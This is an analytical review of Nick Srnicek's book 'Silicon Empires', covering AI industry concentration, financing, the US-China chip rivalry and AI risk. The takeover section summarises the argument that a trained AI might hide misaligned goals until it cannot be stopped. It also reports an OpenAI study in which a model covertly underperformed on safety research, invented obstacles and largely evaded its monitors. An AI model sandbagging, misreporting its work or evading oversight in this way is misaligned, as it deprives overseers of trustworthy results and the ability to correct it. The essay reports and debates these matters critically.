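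Meta has since retreated from this strategy. Srnicek told The Blockchain Socialist in an interview that Meta's newest model was not open, although the company might publish it later. He said Alibaba had also kept its latest model closed. He suggested that training had become too expensive for companies to give the results away. If so, the open strategy may have made sense only while models were relatively cheap to train.

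### Control without ownership

Large companies can profit from smaller AI developers without buying them, which Srnicek calls "control without ownership". *AI interregnum* (Čerkez, 2026) cites the book's figure that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023. A developer that takes their money often trains its models on their clouds, so part of the investment comes back as revenue. The investor also avoids the scrutiny that a full takeover would attract.

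Another method is to hire a company's staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders and most of the employees of Inflection, a chatbot company, and paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. This didn't avoid regulators entirely, because Britain's competition authority decided that the arrangement counted as a merger before allowing it.

"Control" fairly describes what happened to Inflection but is too strong for Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and used to have special rights to its technology. Stratechery reported in 2026 that Microsoft had lost its exclusivity and that OpenAI was turning to Amazon's cloud, although OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft still runs through 2032. OpenAI still needs a large cloud company but has some choice of provider. Cloud companies can charge it less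 above cost as switching between them gets easier.

### Are AI companies platforms?

Srnicek jokes that *Silicon Empires* is "platform capitalism 2.0, but there's no platforms and far less capitalism". He told The Blockchain Socialist that AI companies so far have neither network effects nor the kind of lock-in that makes it hard for customers to leave. When one company releases a better model, people move to it. This makes the frontier strategy risky, because a company can spend billions on a model and lose its customers a few months later.

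Switching may be harder for businesses than for people using a chatbot. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that companies that build their own systems on large models complain of high switching costs. A programmer can try a new model in an afternoon, but a bank that has designed and tested its procedures around one model has much more to redo. Chatbots may also become harder to leave as they learn more about each user. Srnicek worries about this more than he did about social media, because a chatbot can use that information to give advice on someone's health or plans, as well as to choose advertisements. He expects advertising to pay for free chatbots, particularly OpenAI's, which would make them more like the platforms he described in 2017.

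Srnicek also brought data back into his explanation, this time a different kind. Every leading developer has already trained its models on the internet, so he thinks the advantage now comes from specialised data that competitors can't get. He expects large improvements like those in coding and mathematics to follow in biology, health and finance.

Srnicek's point about data is more convincing for health than for mathematics. A computer can often check whether a proof is correct or a program works, so developers can reward a model for right answers and generate more problems for it to practise on. This kind of training depends more on computing power than on secret data. Nobody can check a cancer treatment this way, and hospitals hold many of the records that would help. But his point may also weaken his larger argument, because hospitals, banks and drug companies could demand a share of the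 profits in return for what they know.

### The bubble and OpenAI

All four strategies depend on someone paying for the equipment before the profits arrive. Wray mentions an estimate that the AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble. Srnicek doesn't dismiss the danger, but he thinks focusing on it obscures AI's longer-term effects. He expects any slump to be short, because the technology is promising and leading its development is too valuable for the largest companies to give up.

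He has been more doubtful about OpenAI. In the 2026 interview he was "somewhat skeptical" that companies would build all the computing capacity they had promised, and he singled out OpenAI's spending commitments. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put these at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A few months later OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030.

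Even the lower figure looks ambitious given OpenAI's income. "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating" (Fortune, December 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly. "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (The Next Web, November 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. The two flat months show why Srnicek doubted that OpenAI could pay for everything it had planned, though after a year of such growth they don't show that it will fail.

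Some of the money for this expansion comes from the companies that sell the equipment. Evans (2025) described a $100 billion deal between OpenAI and Nvidia as vendor finance, in which a supplier helps fund its customer's purchases. If the customer runs out of money, the supplier loses both its sales and its investment. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?* argues that the credit behind the boom is more dangerous than high share prices, because one default can lead to others across the financial system.

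Srnicek is probably right that Google or Microsoft could survive a crash, but it is less clear what would happen to their lenders, suppliers and smaller competitors. The equipment left over might also be worth less than it was after the dot-com crash, because AI chips can become outdated within a few years, whereas the cable from that boom stayed useful for many.

### Consolidation or disruption

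The central claim of *Silicon Empires* is that AI is strengthening the companies that already dominated technology, because developing it takes the data, compute and money that the largest of them already have. Srnicek's opponents argue that dominant firms usually lose their position when technology changes, so governments need not worry much about breaking them up. He thinks this is "plain wrong" for AI. A crash that ruined OpenAI and spared Google would support his claim.

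Google is Srnicek's best example. It added AI to its search engine and became one of the leading developers of frontier models, although many people expected when ChatGPT appeared that chatbots would replace search engines and take away its advertising income. Google could draw on DeepMind's research and its own chips, and Srnicek cites an estimate that it now has access to more compute than any other company.

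He contrasts this with Anthropic, which uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia and so can't tailor its models closely to any one of them. At the time of the interview, Anthropic was short of compute and was limiting how much its customers could use. But buying from several suppliers also means that none of them can cut Anthropic off completely or dictate prices.

Anthropic is also the hardest case for his argument. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. The Associated Press (November 2026), in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", reported that it sold about $81 billion of shares to the public that month and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. By 4 December its shares stood about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to the same Fortune article that reported OpenAI's flat revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026)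 had already concluded from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of money was unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near future. If a company this young can raise such sums from the public, it no longer has to rely on Big Tech to fund its growth.

Anthropic still relies on Big Tech for much of its equipment. The sum it raised from the public is less than half of the $175 billion or more that Google was expected to spend on equipment in a year, and Anthropic is likely to spend some of what it raised on chips and cloud services from Google and Amazon. Both companies also own shares in Anthropic, so they benefit when its value rises.

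Another difficulty is Nvidia, which Srnicek didn't write about in *Platform Capitalism* and which AI has since made, at times, the most valuable company in the world. Its rise has forced Amazon and Google to direct a large share of their spending to a supplier they would rather do without, though it hasn't ruined them.

Srnicek's claim can't be tested if Anthropic's success counts as consolidation because it rents Google's chips, and its failure would have counted because Google outlived it. A better test is who ends up with the money. Suppose customers pay an AI developer $100, and it passes $60 of that on to cloud companies. If the $60 fell to $30 because the developer had built its own data centres or negotiated lower prices, it would have taken some of the cloud companies' power. A lasting fall in Google's search income or Amazon's cloud income, caused by a newcomer, would be even clearer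 evidence of disruption. So far Anthropic and Nvidia have joined the dominant companies without displacing any of them.

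## The United States, China and the risks of AI

The first half of *Silicon Empires* deals with companies and the second half with governments. *AI interregnum* highlights Srnicek's remark that ten years earlier he could have ended the book with the AI stack. He no longer thinks that would be enough, because the old arrangement between technology companies and states has collapsed.

### The Silicon Valley consensus

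Srnicek calls that arrangement the "Silicon Valley consensus". American politicians and technology executives agreed that goods and data should cross borders freely, with the United States in the lead. The US government regulated technology companies lightly at home and pressed other countries not to tax or regulate them heavily. Supply chains that began in Chinese factories kept costs low.

According to Wray's review for Jacobin, China's rise ended the consensus. Chinese companies became serious competitors, so American executives had less to gain from open markets. From Donald Trump's first term onwards, politicians put technological dominance ahead of trade. Joe Biden tightened the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Trump's second administration made American supremacy an explicit aim. Srnicek calls the new outlook "technonationalism".

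AI also gave companies new reasons to want the government's help. Data centres need land, water and a lot of electricity, and chips need minerals from abroad. According to a July 2026 review in Public Seminar, companies rely on the state to secure supply chains, grant tax breaks and override local opposition. The armed forces can also offer large, long-term contracts. By Srnicek's account, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of AI at the start of 2024, but all changed their position within a year. The shift was less sudden in cloud computing, where the Pentagon had already divided a contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022.

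Srnicek distinguishes these giants from a "new tech right" of smaller companies, which depend more on government contracts and care less about free trade. They include the military suppliers Palantir and Anduril. Anduril, for example, replaced Microsoft on a $22 billion programme to supply the army with augmented-reality equipment. The group's politics range from libertarian plans for private states to open support for eugenics, but its members share a hostility to "woke" ideas.

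### Who wants to sell chips to China

American policy on chip exports to China has looked inconsistent. After the Biden administration restricted exports in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H20. Trump's second administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December it also agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip that Biden had withheld.

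Srnicek argues that US policy wavers because two groups of companies with conflicting interests both influence it, not because of Trump's temperament. Nvidia and Amazon make money by selling infrastructure around the world, so they want open markets and calm diplomacy. Start-ups such as OpenAI gain more from a nationalist policy that treats their success as a national interest and keeps advanced chips from foreign rivals.

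This fits the H20 reversal, which came days after Nvidia's chief executive met Trump. But the two camps are less stable than Srnicek suggests. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft were backing a bill to make Nvidia serve American customers before Chinese ones. Both companies were short of chips, so their need to buy them outweighed any general preference for open trade here. OpenAI has been helping foreign governments, including that of the United Arab Emirates, to build data centres.

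Sebastian Mallaby offers another explanation in *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation going, and these aims conflict. That could make policy inconsistent even without lobbying.

The government has also restricted companies that might expect to gain from nationalism. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) examines a June 2026 executive order that asked developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release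 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Srnicek's two camps don't explain this well, since export controls were supposed to protect American frontier developers, but the government used them against one.

### China's crackdown

The Chinese government had already asserted its power over technology companies, and on a larger scale. For years it mostly left the big platforms alone so that they could grow. Then in November 2020 it stopped Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, from selling $34 billion of shares, two days before what would have been the largest flotation on record. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised financial regulators in a speech. Regulators then fined other companies, blocked mergers and acted against consumer businesses such as the taxi app DiDi and the delivery company Meituan. Officials said they were preventing the "disorderly expansion of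 capital".

Srnicek argues that the aim was to turn companies away from consumer apps and towards the state's industrial goals. Public Seminar adds that the government was willing to give up financial gains to get its way. Chinese technology shares lost more than a trillion dollars in value. By February 2025, the state had established its authority over the companies but still needed them, and Xi Jinping was meeting Ma and other founders in public to encourage private business.

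### Innovation and diffusion

Srnicek contrasts an American strategy of innovation, which aims to build the best models, with a Chinese strategy of diffusion, which aims to get AI into ordinary use across many industries. He leans towards thinking that China's strategy will prove stronger in the long run.

Srnicek's argument draws on a theory from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that most of the benefits of general-purpose technologies come from other industries adopting them, whereas many accounts of economic power hold that a country rises by dominating the leading industry of its time. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the stronger economy because machine tools and standardised parts spread through its factories. The many ordinary mechanical engineers it had trained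 mattered more for this spread than a few brilliant inventors.

A country with worse AI can gain more from it if more of its economy uses it. Suppose one country's AI raises productivity by 30 per cent wherever firms use it, but only a tenth of the economy does. Another country's AI raises productivity by only 20 per cent, but half the economy uses it. Productivity rises by 3 per cent overall in the first country and 10 per cent in the second.

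Srnicek draws a different lesson from this theory than Ding does. Ding has argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", because it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, and that the United States is better placed to spread AI. A government can have a strategy for spreading technology even if it is not good at doing so.

China does have some advantages. Srnicek told The Blockchain Socialist that surveys find more optimism about AI there. OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI agent act on a user's computer, attracted a small technical following in America but became a craze in China, where even grandmothers reportedly wanted to try it. He wonders how long the optimism will last, because growth is slowing and many workers in their forties already struggle to find jobs.

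Srnicek also argues that China chose diffusion largely out of necessity, because it can't get enough advanced chips to compete at the frontier. Epoch AI (November 2026), in "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap", supports him on the shortage. It estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Epoch AI compares only two sites, but the chip problems it identifies affect the whole of China.

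But China wanted diffusion before the chip shortage. Its 2017 AI plan, published five years before Biden's chip controls, called for using AI throughout manufacturing, farming and transport. It also aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The shortage therefore explains why China has had trouble reaching the innovation goal better than it explains why China sought diffusion.

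A lack of chips also hinders diffusion, since every hospital or factory that uses a model needs computing power to run it. China may be coping with this shortage. TechNode reported in "DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips" (December 2026) that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Running a small, efficient model takes far less computing power than training a frontier one.

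Srnicek doesn't expect the world to split into an American half and a Chinese half, because supply chains are too entangled and many countries will try to use both. He worries more about war. In the interview he said that the conditions that preceded earlier major wars were building up, and pointed to rearmament in Germany and Japan's decision to export weapons again. He makes only two demands in *Silicon Empires*. The United States and China should avoid a war, and big technology companies should not dominate AI.

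### The fear of a takeover

Ding's history may be a poor guide if AI can speed up its own development. A country whose AI systems built ever better successors might pull so far ahead that its rivals would not have the decades they need to catch up through diffusion. According to Extrapolate's notes on its interview with Srnicek, beliefs about how suddenly AGI will arrive already influence American export controls. Srnicek's case for China depends on AGI arriving fairly gradually.

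Srnicek writes little in the book about what AGI might do to humanity. He calls his analysis deflationary, because he wants to avoid both hype and doom, and he puts existential risk outside the book's main subject. He said more about it in an interview with The Blockchain Socialist, published between January and July 2026. AI safety had long put him off because of its links to effective altruism and similar circles, whose politics and style he disliked. He now takes some of its concerns seriously, but not the fear that a superhuman AI will take over the world, which he thinks rests on assumptions about AGI that are unlikely to hold in practice. He didn't say which assumptions, so it is hard to know what evidence would change his mind.

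The best reply comes from people such as Nate Soares, who argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that superintelligent AI could kill everyone within our lifetimes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky start from the fact that an AI's goals are shaped by training, not written in by its developers. Nobody can reliably check which goals result. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and controls more resources. A system that was better at planning than people are might behave well until they could no longer stop it. The argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. It can fail if training produces goals close enough to what people want, or if people discover the problem while they can still fix it.

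Competition makes them less likely to take the time to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Rodriguez that he expects rivalry between the United States and China to override normal safety precautions. Srnicek should find this easy to believe, since his books describe companies and states that can't risk slowing down. The left had already heard a version of the argument from Garrison Lovely, whose *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* (2024) described an obedient AGI as the worker capitalists dream of, with no wages and no union. That gives companies a strong reason to build it before they know how to control it.

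The slow diffusion of AI that Srnicek expects would offer limited protection against a takeover. A takeover would require capable systems only inside AI companies, data centres and armies, and these are adopting AI faster than most of the economy.

The takeover argument assumes that AI can outdo experts at difficult intellectual work, and events since the interview have made this much easier to accept. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) discusses OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to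 match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate Patel hosted later that month, Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. Part of the disagreement is about how far success in mathematics, where computers can check the answers, will carry over to messier work.

The evidence about goals is more ambiguous. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without disclosing this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research, but about 10 per cent when OpenAI described it as safety research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The performance gap grew during training, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

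The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and was not an attempt to seize power. OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases, but nobody had intended the model to refuse covertly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. According to the takeover argument, developers may fail to notice when a model's aims differ from theirs, and OpenAI nearly failed to notice here. Srnicek may still be right that a takeover is unlikely, but he would now need to explain why.

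### Weapons and supervision

Srnicek is much more worried about people using AI as a weapon. He thinks cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and engineered pathogens are entirely possible and could threaten large groups of people or even all of humanity.

The best experiment on the biological danger gives limited reassurance. In "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology", Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory, with or without help from AI models, on tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the other group completed the core tasks, which was not a significant difference. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it provides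 little evidence about trained biologists using later models.

In "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known weapons. A higher threshold covers new weapons, such as the novel viruses Srnicek mentioned, and in November Anthropic judged that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. Cyberattacks may become a problem sooner, because an attacker who needs only software doesn't have to learn laboratory skills such as growing cells.

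These thresholds illustrate Srnicek's complaint about supervision, since Anthropic sets them and also decides when a model has crossed them. He doesn't think humanity's safety should depend on the good intentions of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and he wants international supervision. The American controls that Lawfare describes move some decisions away from companies, but only to a single government that is also competing with China.

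### Bans, data centres and portable data

Srnicek calls most proposals to ban AI "political non-starters", because rival companies and countries would all have to agree. His own proposal, international supervision, faces a similar difficulty. It would require less of each country than a ban, but the United States and China would still have to let outsiders check what they were building. He admits that this is a long way off but considers it essential, an argument Soares could also make for a worldwide freeze.

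Srnicek is also sceptical that campaigns will stop the construction of data centres, but he thinks the campaigns give communities something to bargain with. Local governments used to offer tax breaks and cheap energy just so they could announce a billion-dollar investment. Now they can insist that the company keep electricity prices from rising, upgrade the grid, build renewable energy and pay its taxes. Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that public anger about AI in the United States has mostly taken the form of protests and votes against data centres, though someone also shot at the home of a politician who had backed one.

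Srnicek says that if Maine refuses data centres, the companies will build in Texas. But if they can move that easily, Maine can't demand much from them either, which weakens this strategy. Communities have real leverage only where good sites are scarce or where enough places make the same demands.

He also wants data portability, so that people can change AI provider without losing their information, including what a chatbot has learned about them. He compares this to telephone networks, where a Vodafone customer can call a friend on O2. He wants the connections between models and other software to stay open as well, and welcomed Anthropic's decision to hand its Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for such connections, to the Linux Foundation.

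### Europe and the open alternative

Srnicek gives three reasons for Europe to want its own AI. A foreign government could cut off Europe's supply, American companies are harder to regulate than European ones, and the profits currently go abroad. But he thinks the EU is spreading its money over everything from giant data centres to applications without deciding what it is trying to achieve. The EU could spend $200 billion on an excellent frontier model and see a better one appear three months later.

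Europe has not narrowed its aims much since. "EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team" (Xinhua, November 2026) reported plans for seven AI "gigafactories" costing about €30 billion, roughly a fifth of what Google alone was expected to spend on equipment in 2026. Srnicek doesn't say what Europe should concentrate on, and he doubts that models for particular European languages would stay useful for long. His argument about diffusion suggests that Europe should help its hospitals and manufacturers use AI well and leave the most advanced models to others.

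That would still leave Europe dependent on foreign models, so Srnicek proposes a shared repository of open models and the software needed to use them. American, Chinese and European developers could all contribute, and any country could then buy from an American or Chinese company or build its own system from the open material. The repository would also limit what commercial providers could charge. He thinks digital sovereignty projects should fund it together, which may be necessary now that Meta and Alibaba are publishing less. At the time of the interview, he estimated that open models were about six months behind closed ones and feared the gap would widen.

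This proposal conflicts with his fears about weapons. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once it has published the parameters, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and train the safeguards out of it, and no international supervisor can recall the copies. Srnicek finds it extremely worrying that anyone might be able to use an open model to create a new virus, and says he has no easy answer and that this is not his field.

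A partial answer would be to test each model before publication and keep the most dangerous ones out of the repository. Countries could still share those models through supervised public data centres, without handing out copies. The six-month delay that Srnicek regrets would help, because it gives governments time to learn what closed models can do before open ones can do the same. But the repository's models would then be weaker than the best American and Chinese ones, and would have to stay further behind as the most advanced models became more dangerous.
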